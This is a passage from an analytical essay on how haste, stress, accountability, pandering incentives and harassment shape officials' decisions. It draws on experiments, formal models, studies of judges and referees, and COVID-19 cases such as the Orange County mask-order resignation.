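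The hypothesis has been tested less than its influence would suggest. Staw and colleagues based it on a review of existing research, including mid-century experiments on stress, and collected no new data. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* later tested it and found that threats affected organisations' actions as predicted, but opportunities did not. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of work and found that many researchers who cite the theory depart from its assumptions. It remains unclear which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

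A rival theory predicts the opposite in some cases. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people who face a loss often take bigger risks to avoid it. George (2006) draws on both theories to explain how decision-makers respond when their organisation's legitimacy is at stake, a situation close to the one a pressure campaign creates. An oversight body under attack might therefore retreat to its usual procedure or gamble on a dramatic gesture. It seems safer to predict that the body will consult fewer people than to predict what it will then choose.

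### Stress in the laboratory and in office

Experiments can measure the effects of stress more precisely than studies of organisations. In a typical experiment, researchers ask some participants to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unsmiling panel, or to hold a hand in ice water. Other participants do a similar but less stressful task. Both groups then make decisions, often in gambling games where some choices lose money over time.

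*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 sets of results from 1,829 people. Stressed participants made slightly worse and riskier decisions, with an average difference of 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, about 57% of unstressed people would do better than the average stressed person, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. The difference was 0.26 in tasks where it was a mistake to chase rewards and take risks, and almost zero (0.01) in other tasks. Psychological stressors such as giving a speech had a clearer effect than physical ones such as ice water.

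*The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined results from many other experiments, which tested mental abilities that decisions depend on. It found that acute stress impairs working memory, which holds information in mind, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of looking at a problem. This fits the electric-shock experiments, in which people offered solutions too soon. An official whose working memory is impaired by stress may also lose track of a third option while arguing about the first two.

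Stress does not always harm judgement. Across 11 studies, it had no clear effect on how strongly people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. In Shields (2016), stressed participants scored higher than the others on decision-making competence, a set of skills that includes applying rules consistently and not being swayed by how a question is framed. Brief stress may sharpen attention for some tasks and harm performance on others.

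These experiments only partly resemble the director's week. Laboratory stress lasts for minutes, and the hormones it releases fade within hours. Participants know that it will end and that they can leave. Threats to an official can continue for weeks and reach her at home, disrupting her sleep and frightening her family. No ethics committee would let researchers reproduce this, so nobody knows how to scale up a difference of 0.17 standard deviations to match it.

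Perhaps more importantly, participants in the gambling game can't make the ice water stop by choosing one card over another, but the director may believe that she can end the threats by switching off the software. If she does, her stress gives her a reason to prefer that decision as well as straining her thinking, and the laboratory studies measure only the strain.

Experienced advisers and set routines may protect officials from the effects of fear, as they may have protected the leaders in Schafer and Crichlow's cases. The laboratory evidence is reason enough to expect fear to do some harm, but it does not show that frightened officials are generally unable to decide well.

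### When scrutiny improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on how having to explain themselves affects people's thinking in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, and found that only some kinds of accountability improve it. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, judge how people reached a decision more than what they decided, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

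*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) gives the clearest evidence that not knowing the audience's views matters. Participants gave their opinions on political issues. Some expected to justify themselves to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose politics they didn't know. Those who knew the person's politics tended to shift their stated opinions toward that person's views, which took little thought. Those who didn't know considered more sides of the issue, presumably because they had to prepare for objections from any direction.

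The director knows what her audience wants because thousands of people have written to tell her. Agreeing with them is the easiest way to prepare for their questions. She might think harder if she faced two campaigns of similar size with opposite demands, though her position would be less comfortable.

The timing of scrutiny matters because people interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock (1983) gave participants the evidence from a murder case in different orders. People who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first. People who learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict did not make this mistake, but those who learned only afterwards were as biased as those who never had to justify theirs.

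A rapid campaign usually begins after officials have formed a view. The health authority chose the software, tested it and defended its cost long before Monday's newspaper report. The director's staff may never have expected to explain publicly why they accepted its error rate, so the campaign comes too late to make them weigh the original evidence more carefully. It can still affect how they treat new evidence, such as the doctors' reports, if they have not yet made up their minds about it.

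People who join these campaigns also tend to judge a decision by its result. Their messages are about a man who died, and few of them will ask which options the director considered or how she weighed longer queues against software errors. Experiments suggest that this focus makes decisions worse. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people made better judgements when they expected to explain their method, while holding them accountable only for results did not help and sometimes did harm. Being judged only on the result adds worry without showing people how to reach a better one.

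The remaining conditions are more mixed. Most people who join a campaign know little about the software, but the doctors are well informed, and the public has a legitimate reason to ask. However, the effect of accountability depends partly on how the decision-maker sees her audience. Thirty threats make it easier for her to see all 9,000 correspondents as a mob, and she may then stop thinking their questions deserve an answer.

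### Surrender and stubbornness

Pressure may also lead officials to defend a position they have already taken rather than move toward the crowd. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked some participants for their opinions before telling them that they would have to justify those opinions. These participants spent their effort on finding reasons why they had been right instead of shifting toward the audience, and their thinking became more rigid. Tetlock and his colleagues call this defensive bolstering.

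The effect can do harm when the original decision was bad. In *The Trapped Administrator*, Fox and Staw (1979) asked students to play administrators whose chosen investment was failing. Some learned that their jobs were insecure and that the board had doubted the choice from the start. These students were the most likely to commit more money to it. A campaign that demands the director's resignation puts her in a similar position. If she switches the software off, she seems to admit that her critics were right about both her and the software.

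Later experiments found ways to reduce this stubbornness. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) gave participants a losing product to manage. Participants invested less in it when they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on the result. They also invested less when a minimum target was set in advance, or when they were reassured that failure would not count against them. An official's employer can put all of these measures in place before a crisis starts, whereas an online campaign offers none of them.

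Some people respond to scrutiny by avoiding the decision. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, asked participants to decide whether to allow a drug that would help many patients and harm some. Those who had to justify their decision were more reluctant to admit a new drug to the market, and more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else. At the health authority, this could mean commissioning an inquiry that reports in the spring while the software keeps running. More time to investigate is sometimes useful, but here the motive would be to avoid blame.

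Most of these experiments used students who had to explain themselves to one or two people, with no job or reputation at risk. They are good evidence of the direction of the effects, but weak evidence of their size among officials. They also help explain why similar campaigns can have opposite results, since much depends on whether the official has already taken a public position.

If the authority's press office told reporters on Monday that the software was safe, the director will probably spend the week defending that statement, and she will look for flaws in the doctors' reports when they arrive. If the authority said nothing on Monday, she is more likely to lean toward switching the software off. She may then accept the same reports without checking whether the errors came from the software or from a mistyped blood pressure.

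## When officials choose what the crowd wants against their own evidence

An official can withstand haste and fear, read the evidence correctly and still decide against it. In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a difficult re-election campaign against an opponent who was talking about Communist influence in the state. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear they were not Communists, though seven months earlier he had denounced a plan to demand loyalty oaths from University of California teachers. Kenneth Shotts, a political economist interviewed by Snyder (2011), says Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably be ineffective.

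Shotts uses the case as an example of pandering. Models of pandering show when an able official who knows better than the public has a reason to follow public opinion anyway. They do not assume that the official is foolish or corrupt.

### Why timing matters

In 2001 Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron modelled a leader who wants to be re-elected and knows more than the voters about which policy will work. Chipman (2016) explains in *Political Machinations* that the leader's choice depends largely on how soon voters will judge her. If she chooses an unpopular policy early in her term, voters have time to see whether it works. Close to an election, they will probably not see the effects before they vote, so the popular policy is safer even if she expects it to fail. She is most tempted to choose it in a close race. A leader who is far ahead can choose an unpopular policy and still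 win, and one who is far behind may gamble on an unpopular policy that voters could come to appreciate.

Voters may also demand more proof for unpopular choices. Snyder describes a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth in which voters keep a leader who made the popular choice unless somebody proves it wrong, but keep one who made the unpopular choice only if somebody proves it right. News coverage usually reduces pandering because voters learn from it which policies work. But reporters make honest mistakes, and a leader who fears they will wrongly criticise a sound but unpopular decision may avoid making it.

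Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, work out how quickly the truth has to emerge for an official to follow her own evidence. In their model, the official knows which of two actions is better, while voters have only an opinion. She wants to make the choice she believes in and to keep her post. Let δ be the value she puts on keeping the post divided by the value she puts on making her preferred choice now. Let q be the probability that voters learn which action was right before they decide whether to keep her.

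Suppose the unpopular action is right, the official wants to take it, and voters reward the popular choice unless they learn the truth in time, which happens with probability q. If she takes the unpopular action, she keeps her post with probability q. If she takes the popular one, she keeps it with probability 1 − q. Pandering therefore improves her chance of staying by 1 − 2q, and she prefers to pander when δ(1 − 2q) is greater than 1, where δ is how much she values her post relative to the decision. An official who values her post twice as much as the decision (δ = 2) has a reason to pander when q is below 25%. Once q reaches 50%, she has no such reason, however much she wants the post. If feedback is fast enough, accountability can even lead officials with interests of their own to choose what is best for the public, because voters will find out if they don't.

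Pandering also gives officials less reason to collect evidence. An official who expects to follow the public gains little from an expensive investigation and may prefer to commission an opinion poll. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials whom voters cannot remove, especially when the public knows little about the issue and takes a long time to learn whether a decision was right. But they would give these officials narrower powers and leave the most important decisions to elected politicians, because elections let the public remove officials who do not share its interests.

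The director of the health authority is appointed, but she has less protection than the appointed officials in Maskin and Tirole's model. The minister can dismiss her, and Maskin and Tirole leave out pressure from superiors because it is harder to model. Even a secure post would not stop strangers from threatening her at home.

### A worked example

Suppose a panel has to decide whether to withdraw a product, such as the health authority's software. The public thinks there is a 70% chance that withdrawal is right, and the panel accepts this as a fair starting point. The panel then runs a test that is correct 80% of the time, whether the right choice is to withdraw the product or keep it. The test favors keeping it.

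The test can point to keeping the product either because keeping it is right and the test is correct (a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) or because withdrawal is right and the test is wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The test therefore points to keeping the product 38% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, keeping is right in those cases with a probability of 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. Over many such decisions, a panel would be right 80% of the time if it always followed the test and 70% of the time if it always followed the public.

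Let V be the value to the panel of being right, and C the harm it suffers for defying the public, from bad press to threats. The panel can expect 0.63V − C if it keeps the product and 0.37V if it withdraws it, so it will keep the product only if C is below about 0.26V. Above that limit, even a panel that understands the evidence perfectly will withdraw the product while believing that this is probably the wrong decision.

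The limit depends heavily on the accuracy of the test:

| Accuracy of the test | Probability that keeping is right when the test points to it | Highest cost of defiance the panel will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.39 | None, because the public is more likely to be right |
| 70% | 0.50 | Zero |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.26V |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.59V |
| 95% | 0.89 | 0.78V |

Threats raise C, the harm the panel expects from bad press, without adding any information about the product. Suppose being right is worth 100 to the panel and C is 15. If an 80% accurate test favors keeping the product, the panel will keep it, because C is below the limit of 26. If threats add 20, C rises to 35 and the panel drops the product. It would still have kept the product if the test had been 90% accurate. If a second, independent test with 80% accuracy also favored keeping the product, the probability that keeping it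 is right would be 0.87, and the limit would rise to about 75.

Slow feedback lowers the limit. If the panel gets credit for being right only when the truth emerges before anyone judges the panel, and the chance of that is one in four, the limit falls from 0.26V to about 0.07V. Panel members who care about being right for its own sake will withstand more pressure.

If the test is less than 70% accurate, the panel should side with the public even when it faces no penalty for defiance. It is then following the better evidence rather than pandering. But the 0.7 probability that the public is right needs some basis. If thousands of people are repeating one newspaper report, as in an availability cascade, the panel should count it as one report. If the panel started from 0.5 instead, the same 80% accurate test would give a 0.8 probability that keeping the product is right, and the limit would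 rise to 0.6V. Several independent reports of errors from doctors, however, could justify starting above 0.7.

The example also treats both mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly keeping the product would do twice as much harm as wrongly withdrawing it, withdrawal is the better choice even after the test, because 0.37 × 2 is more than 0.63. An outsider who sees the panel go against its own test therefore can't tell whether it was pandering or being careful, unless the panel wrote down beforehand how it would weigh the two mistakes.

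Members of a panel may also pander before they vote. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians who each have private evidence about the best policy and discuss it behind closed doors. Under certain conditions, they have an electoral incentive to misrepresent their evidence so that their colleagues will adopt the popular policy. The group could then choose badly even if it correctly weighed everything it heard, and a reviewer reading the minutes would find nothing wrong.

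### How threats change who takes the job

Threats can make decisions worse even if no official ever gives in to one. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a pressure group that offers an official a bribe for a favour and threatens to punish her if she refuses. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead", the choice that drug cartels offered Colombian officials. The punishment can be violence, but also a smear campaign in the media or legal harassment.

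Suppose an official's post pays 100, and doing a favour for a group would leave her 30 worse off through guilt and the risk of being caught. Without threats, the group has to offer a bribe of 30, which leaves her with 100 whether she accepts or refuses. If the group can also threaten a punishment equivalent to losing 20, a bribe of 10 is enough. She then ends up with 80 whether she accepts (100 + 10 − 30) or refuses (100 − 20). The threat makes the post worth 20 less to her, however honest she is.

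In the model, people's private-sector wages match their ability. Anyone who could earn more than 80 elsewhere will not apply, so the best available candidate is less able than before. Higher pay attracts better candidates, but at any given salary the candidates are worse when threats are possible. Dal Bó and colleagues add that compensating people for the risk of violence could require very high salaries, so reducing the scope for this kind of influence may be cheaper.

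They also give examples of officials leaving under pressure. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. In Argentina, banks could easily sue their regulators. Mario Blejer, the president of the central bank, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because the bank was struggling to attract distinguished professionals. He resigned after Congress refused.

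The model describes online harassment imperfectly, because people who send threats rarely offer a bribe as well. An earlier model, in *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), comes closer because it has threats but no bribes. It also helps explain how countries come to have "inept politicians".

A more serious difficulty is that the 2006 model measures ability by what someone could earn elsewhere. Many capable people accept lower pay for public work because they believe in it, and they may also put up with more abuse. Threats could then leave more officials with strong convictions or a high tolerance for abuse, without lowering average ability. That would still be a problem for an oversight body that needs members willing to change their minds.

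### Judges before an election

Elected judges are a good test of the theory because they make many similar decisions at different times before an election. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there serve ten-year terms, after which voters decide whether to keep them, with no opponent on the ballot. The study accounted for the severity of each crime, the defendant's record and the habits of individual judges.

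Judges gave sentences about three months longer when an election was imminent than when they had just won one, a large difference given that the median sentence was about 12 months. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time in these cases to approaching elections.

Huber and Gordon estimated that even the harshest judge in the sample gave longer sentences as the vote approached. If judges had simply been moving closer to their voters' views, some harsh judges should have become more lenient. Huber and Gordon think sentences lengthened because voters hear mainly about lenient ones. If a judge releases a man early and he commits another robbery, his victims and the police have reason to publicise it. Almost every prisoner complains that his sentence is too long, so complaints about harshness attract little notice. The director faces the same imbalance, since deaths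 from longer queues are harder to notice.

The public opinion that judges fear may rest on little information. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. A much smaller proportion of those who read a more detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient.

Judges elsewhere do not always behave this way. In *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, Dippel and Poyker (2019) applied the same method to severe crimes in ten states. They found longer sentences before elections in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three states in their sample where earlier researchers had found the same pattern. They found no such pattern in Georgia, Minnesota or Kentucky, and their results for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive. They also found no significant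 effect in Virginia, which appoints its judges.

Competition seems to explain the differences best. In the three states with a clear pattern, a judge's campaign had 30 to 35 donors on average, compared with 6 in Kentucky and 20 in Minnesota. This fits Shotts's point about close races, although ten states are too few to settle the matter. It also suggests that officials pander when they face a realistic risk of removal, not whenever someone has the power to remove them.

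There is no objective test of whether a sentence is correct, so these studies show that the election calendar affected sentences but not that the later ones were wrong. The pressure also differed from an online attack, because judges knew the election date years in advance and worried mainly about losing their post. The data don't show what judges would have done if thousands of people had demanded a particular sentence within days, or if some of those people had known the judges' home addresses.

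### Referees with and without a crowd

Football referees face a crowd that wants a specific decision immediately. At the end of a match, the referee adds time for injuries and other stoppages. Chicago Booth's *Are You Blind, Ref?* explains that many referees do not keep track of the time lost and that the rules leave them some discretion. When one team leads by a goal, it wants less added time and its opponent wants more.

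Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, found that Spanish referees shortened close matches when the home team was ahead and lengthened them when it was behind, but showed no such bias when the match wasn't close. The bias also changed when the rewards for winning increased, and it varied with the size and composition of the crowd. Garicano and colleagues conclude that referees wanted to satisfy the crowd.

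Football referees' favoritism toward home teams is small but persistent. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (2024) used ten seasons of data from the top leagues in England, Spain, Italy, Germany and France. In matches with a one-goal difference, referees added about 13 seconds more stoppage time when this helped the home team.

Because of the pandemic, several countries finished their 2020 football seasons in empty stadiums, with the same leagues and almost the same rules. Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2020) found that referees gave away teams fewer yellow cards (formal warnings) when there was no crowd. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between large and small crowds, because clubs that attract big crowds differ from small clubs in other ways. But players may also have behaved differently without a crowd, so the change in cards may not be entirely due to the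 referees.

A referee who hears 50,000 people shout for a foul may sincerely believe he saw one. If so, he isn't strictly pandering, because a panderer knows the call is wrong. An official who misreads the evidence needs a better way to examine it, while a panderer needs protection from the consequences of acting on it.

A referee also has only seconds to decide, alone and in front of the crowd. The health authority's director has four days, a staff and a set of software logs, so she should rely less on the public's reaction. But a referee in an empty stadium has no crowd to face, while a director who stops reading her email still knows what people want and will still see them at the supermarket.

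### Drug approvals and patient groups

The closest evidence on regulators comes from a 2002 study of how quickly the FDA approved new drugs, by Daniel Carpenter, who later led the research on drug-review deadlines. Carpenter treated each review as a decision about when to stop learning about a drug. Waiting gives the agency more information about the drug's safety but prolongs complaints from patients who want it now. Because an approval is hard to take back, the agency has a reason to wait until the drawbacks of further delay outweigh the value of learning more.

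Carpenter found that approvals came faster for diseases that received more media coverage and for diseases whose richest patient organisation had more money. This fits the pandering models, because attention increases the pressure on the agency to decide quickly without changing what the agency knows about the drug.

Faster approval is not necessarily worse, though. Reporters and donors may pay most attention to the diseases that most urgently need a treatment, and the agency should hurry in those cases. Patient groups can also tell reviewers which risks patients would accept. Carpenter measured how long the agency took, so his results can't show whether reviewers approved drugs they privately thought unsafe.

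The pressure he studied also built up over months or years and fell on a large agency whose reviewers are mostly unknown to the public. Patient groups usually want a regulator to allow something sooner, whereas the people writing to the director want her to stop something. Withdrawing software is easier to reverse than approving a drug, so she could switch it off on Friday and tell herself she will switch it back on once the logs are clear. But she would then have to face the same public opposition again.

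## Public health officials during COVID-19

The pandemic put thousands of American health officials in a position much like that of the health authority's director. They had to decide about closures, masks and vaccines while the evidence was still incomplete, and their decisions cost some people their income. Most worked for county or city departments that had rarely attracted much attention.

### How common harassment was

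*Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of these officials' experience. It combines press and public records with a survey that the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) sent to 2,430 local health departments in the winter of 2020–21. Only 583 (24%) answered, and 57% of those reported harassment, with 1,499 reports in all.

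The figure of 1,499 comes from a checklist on which respondents ticked kinds of harassment and marked whether the target was the department, its leaders or other staff. It does not count individual incidents, so fifty threats against one director could add only one to the total. The most common kind was general backlash on social media, which affected 51% of departments. That category could include personal insults, but also a Facebook group calling for an official's dismissal, which is harsh criticism rather than harassment. Direct threats to someone's safety affected 15% of departments, and doxxing affected 9%.

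Departments under attack may have been especially keen to answer the survey, or too busy to answer it, so the true percentages could be lower or higher. Still, at least 88 departments had received a threat.

Other surveys covered ordinary staff as well as leaders. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed 26,174 state and local health workers in spring 2021. About 23% had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their work, and 12% had received job-related threats (Bryant-Genevier, Rao and colleagues, *Symptoms of Depression, Anxiety, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidal Ideation*, 2021). NACCHO's *Harassment Targeting Local Public Health Associated with Dire Outcomes* (2022) gives a lower figure for local employees, almost one in six. Harassment of leaders was more common, with 43% of departments reporting it in Ward and colleagues' survey.

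Scientists who spoke to the media also became targets. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Texas, had received threats since 2018 over a book defending vaccines. In *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*, he told CIDRAP News that the attacks became more dangerous once he began appearing regularly on cable news and national politicians named him as an enemy.

A substantial minority of US adults thought business closures justified harassing or threatening public health officials. For *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials*, Topazian, McGinty and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,086 adults in November 2020 and again in summer 2021, with slightly different wording. The share who thought closures at least moderately justified harassment rose from 20% to 25%, and the share who said the same of threats rose from 15% to 21%. Among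 people who trusted science "a lot", support for threats rose from 7% to 15%, so distrust of science can't be the whole explanation. Probably few of these people have ever threatened anyone, but someone who does has less reason to expect disapproval from friends.

### Distress and departures

Ward and colleagues found records of 222 state and local health officials who left their posts between March 2020 and January 2021. Of these, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 lost their jobs and 24 left in other ways. Reports of harassment accompanied 36% of the departures.

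Ward and colleagues warn against concluding that harassment drove out more than a third of the officials. Of the 30 officials in their records who received direct threats, only 10 left. But this ratio isn't a good estimate of how often threats drive officials out, because the records cover only officials who left or whose departure seemed possible. They would omit an official who was threatened but never considered leaving.

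Officials also said they left, or wanted to, because they felt that politicians ignored their expertise, their departments lacked staff and money, and neighbours blamed them for rules they had not made. In the survey, 25 departments had lost leaders because of political pressure or conflict.

Later accounts are sometimes less cautious than this. University of Delaware researchers surveyed health department staff in 23 states in autumn 2020 and summer 2021 (Horney, Harjivan and colleagues, *Threats to public health workers*, 2023). Citing the paper, CIDRAP News reported that a third of public health leaders had retired, resigned or lost their jobs because of threats. That figure probably comes from Ward and colleagues' 36%, which is a share of the leaders who left, not of all leaders. There were about 2,500 departments, so the 222 departures equal roughly 9% of that number.

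Harassment was only one of the strains on health workers. In the CDC survey, 59% of those who had felt bullied, threatened or harassed had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 30% of the others. The gap was wider for workload, with symptoms in 45% of those who felt overwhelmed and 15% of those who did not. When the CDC repeated the survey in 2022, harassment was almost unchanged at 23%, but PTSD symptoms had fallen from 37% to 28%, according to *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation* (Koné, Horter and colleagues, 2022). The share of people working more than 60 hours a week had roughly halved. Both surveys used volunteers, and many of the second group had not taken part in the first, so the comparison only suggests that an agency can relieve some of the strain by hiring more people, even if it can't stop the abuse.

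Support from colleagues and police may also affect who stays. Kris Ehresmann, a senior health official in Minnesota, received daily hate mail and retired early in 2022, which she had already been considering. Jeff Duchin, the health officer for Seattle and King County, had people come to his house to threaten him. He remained in office and told CIDRAP News that the sheriff had supported him well.

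Most of these studies measure distress and turnover rather than policy, so they can't show how often harassment changed a decision or whether the new decision was worse. Ward and colleagues could not identify a recent policy dispute behind about two-thirds of the departures and near-departures in their records.

Burke, Distler and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine officials for *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19*. One had stopped attending board meetings in person after being confronted in a car park by an opponent of vaccines. Another expected the county's lawyers to confirm that the health officer had the authority to act, but not to defend that authority in court. A third said that public records requests took up a lot of staff time. Such requests are a legitimate way to hold officials to account, but they leave staff less time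 to work on the next decision.

According to ReachMD's *Threats to Public Health Workers*, which republished an announcement of the Delaware research, health leaders also felt pressure to alter data to support lifting restrictions. Altering data would damage a decision more directly than stress does, because it would mislead everyone who relied on the data. The announcement does not report how many leaders gave in.

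### Orange County, June 2020

Events in Orange County, a California county of about 3.2 million people south of Los Angeles, can be followed almost day by day. Its health officer in spring 2020 was Dr. Nichole Quick. State law gave her broad powers to close or reopen businesses on medical grounds, but the county's elected supervisors employed her, as Santana (2020) explains in *Orange County Public Health Officer Abruptly Resigns Under Pressure Over Mask Order*.

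On May 23, as restaurants and shopping centres were about to reopen, Quick ordered people to wear face coverings in public when they could not stay six feet apart. The county handled the announcement badly, and she amended the order five days later. Santana writes that nearly all of Quick's orders needed rewriting soon after their release. The sheriff said he would not enforce the face-covering order.

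Nearly a hundred people came to a supervisors' meeting in late May, and many waited hours to speak against the order. DailyNurse's *Public Health Officials Under Siege* reports that one speaker raised the possibility of invoking the right to bear arms. Another read out Quick's home address and her boyfriend's name. Quick, who was listening by phone, left the meeting. The sheriff's department gave her a security detail after what officials considered a death threat, and protesters later came to her house with a banner that showed her with a Hitler moustache.

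Two supervisors, Don Wagner and Michelle Steel, repeatedly questioned the order. Steel denounced the threats, but Santana writes that no supervisor effectively defended Quick at the meetings. Quick said she would keep the order until infections and hospitalisations eased. She resigned on June 8, and the county paid her $75,000 in severance.

Clayton Chau, the director of the county's health agency, took over as interim health officer. On June 9 he said he did not foresee changing the mask order. KQED's *Orange County Health Officer Resigns Due to Threats Over Face Mask Order* reports that hotels and cinemas were due to reopen that Friday, and he wanted to first see what happened. He planned to examine infection and hospitalisation figures for the next 21 days.

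Two days later he replaced the mask requirement with a strong recommendation. He said at the news conference that masks slowed the spread of the virus and saved lives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Orange County rescinds coronavirus mask mandate amid pushback, resignation* (2020). A week later, on June 18, Governor Gavin Newsom required masks throughout California, so Orange County's residents had to wear them again.

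### Whether the threats changed the decision

Chau said he wanted the county's rules to match the state's and that public pushback had not influenced him. When residents thanked the supervisors for pressuring him, Steel replied that the supervisors had only asked him questions (Voice of OC, *Orange County Residents Again Required to Wear Coronavirus Masks*, 2020).

Some evidence supports his account. The neighbouring counties of Riverside and San Bernardino had already replaced their mask requirements with recommendations. Orange County officials also pointed out that the county's death rate and share of positive tests compared well with those of its neighbours. A doctor can also believe that masks work but doubt that a rule the sheriff won't enforce will persuade more people to wear them.

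The timing is harder to explain. The county's three largest daily increases in infections had all come within the previous week. On Tuesday, Chau had cited Friday's reopening of more businesses as a reason to keep the mask order. Thursday's order, County of Orange's *New Amended Orders and Strong Recommendations* (2020), cited state guidance on the same reopening as the reason for revising the rules. Its long list of supporting evidence still included federal advice that everyone should wear a mask because people without symptoms can spread the virus, and contained no evidence against requiring masks.

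A recommendation may have been the better policy, but Chau's decision process was poor. He had named the information he needed and how long it would take to collect, then decided 19 days early, an example of what Janis calls poor information search.

The threats probably affected the decision mainly by helping to remove Quick. Supervisor Doug Chaffee said the situation had been too much for her and she had three young children, according to KFI AM 640's *O.C. Health Officer Resigns After Receiving Death Threats Over Face Masks* (2020). The county's medical association also blamed the threats. Santana gives at least as much weight to the hostile supervisors, who could have put pressure on any health officer without help from the protesters. Chau answered to the same supervisors and knew what had happened to his predecessor. The public record does not show which of these mattered most to him,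 or whether Quick would have held out for another three weeks.

The crowd at the meetings was also a poor guide to public opinion. While opponents filled the room, other residents sent officials many emails defending the order. Local unions tried to hold a press conference in favour of masks, but opponents shoved them and shut it down, according to an organiser.

Replacing Quick's mask order with a recommendation probably had too small an effect on health to detect. The change lasted a week, and the sheriff had refused to enforce the original order. Masks also remained compulsory in food shops, restaurants and pharmacies under an April ordinance, as KFI AM 640 notes in *OC Modifies Mask Order to 'Recommendation'* (2020). The county's death toll did rise from 202 on June 11 to 250 on June 18, and its death and hospitalisation rates overtook those of three neighbouring counties. But COVID-19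 usually takes weeks to kill, so most of those who died that week must have caught the virus while Quick's order was still in force.

### The case for public resistance

Many people who opposed pandemic rules had good reasons. A health officer knows how a virus spreads, but has no special expertise in judging how many lost jobs or missed school days are worth accepting to slow it. Few voters had chosen these officials or could remove them. Topazian and colleagues found that people with lower incomes and less education were more likely to think harassment justified, and noted that business closures hit these groups especially hard. This suggests that some of the anger behind the harassment came from real losses, though it doesn't excuse the harassment.

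Some restrictions also had weak support. Geoffrey Leung, a doctor in Riverside County's health system, favoured masks but asked whether it made sense to require one for somebody walking or cycling alone. His objection is strong against blanket outdoor rules but weaker against Quick's order, which applied only when people could not keep their distance.

Wagner asked Chau whether masks would be necessary "until the end of time or until there's a vaccine". The question was hostile, but the order did have a weakness, because Quick had said that rates must ease without publicly setting a number. A preset threshold (a measurable condition, chosen in advance, that triggers a stated action) would have let Chau give Wagner a firmer answer than a promise to look at the figures.

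Separating the kinds of pressure in Orange County shows how much of it could have helped the health officer:

| What happened | Kind of pressure | What the health officer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Residents spoke against the order, and others wrote to defend it | Criticism and protest | Why people objected, though not how many agreed |
| The sheriff refused to enforce the order | Opposition from another official | The order would depend on voluntary compliance |
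| Supervisors asked how long masks would be necessary | Pressure from superiors | The order needed a clear end point |
| A speaker read out Quick's address, and somebody threatened her life | Harassment | Nothing about masks |

Officials could have dealt with the first three without the fourth. In Riverside County they voted unanimously to withdraw local orders stricter than the governor's, including the mask requirement. The resulting policy was much the same as Chau's, but residents could see who had chosen it and vote against them at the next election. A lawsuit has a similar advantage, because a judge has to give reasons and either side can usually appeal, though neither method guarantees a good decision.

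Research on harassment often combines these kinds of pressure. In *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026) analysed 50 newspaper articles that described 87 incidents. They define harassment as all forms of opposition, including dismissal. Of the 115 examples they categorised, 36 were protests, legal actions, dismissals, a blocked appointment or criticism by politicians. Some of these were also abusive. In Idaho, for instance, protesters banged on the doors of health board members attending a meeting from home. But the 28 violent threats and eight violent acts are a better measure of how often officials faced intimidation than the total.

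### Laws that reduced health officers' powers

The opposition had a more lasting effect through legislation. At least 25 states passed laws limiting public health authorities' emergency powers, according to Jennifer Horney and colleagues, quoted in CIDRAP News. Horney called such laws very shortsighted because health officials may need those powers to stop a deadly outbreak.

Changing the law is a legitimate response to officials who seem to have too much power. It also fits Maskin and Tirole's advice that officials whom voters can't remove should have narrower powers. But legislators were reacting to one disease, and the laws will also apply to the next, which may be deadlier or spread differently. Moving decisions to elected politicians can also delay those decisions and increase the risk of pandering. The number of states that passed such laws doesn't show how much power each law took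 away, so the overall harm is unclear.

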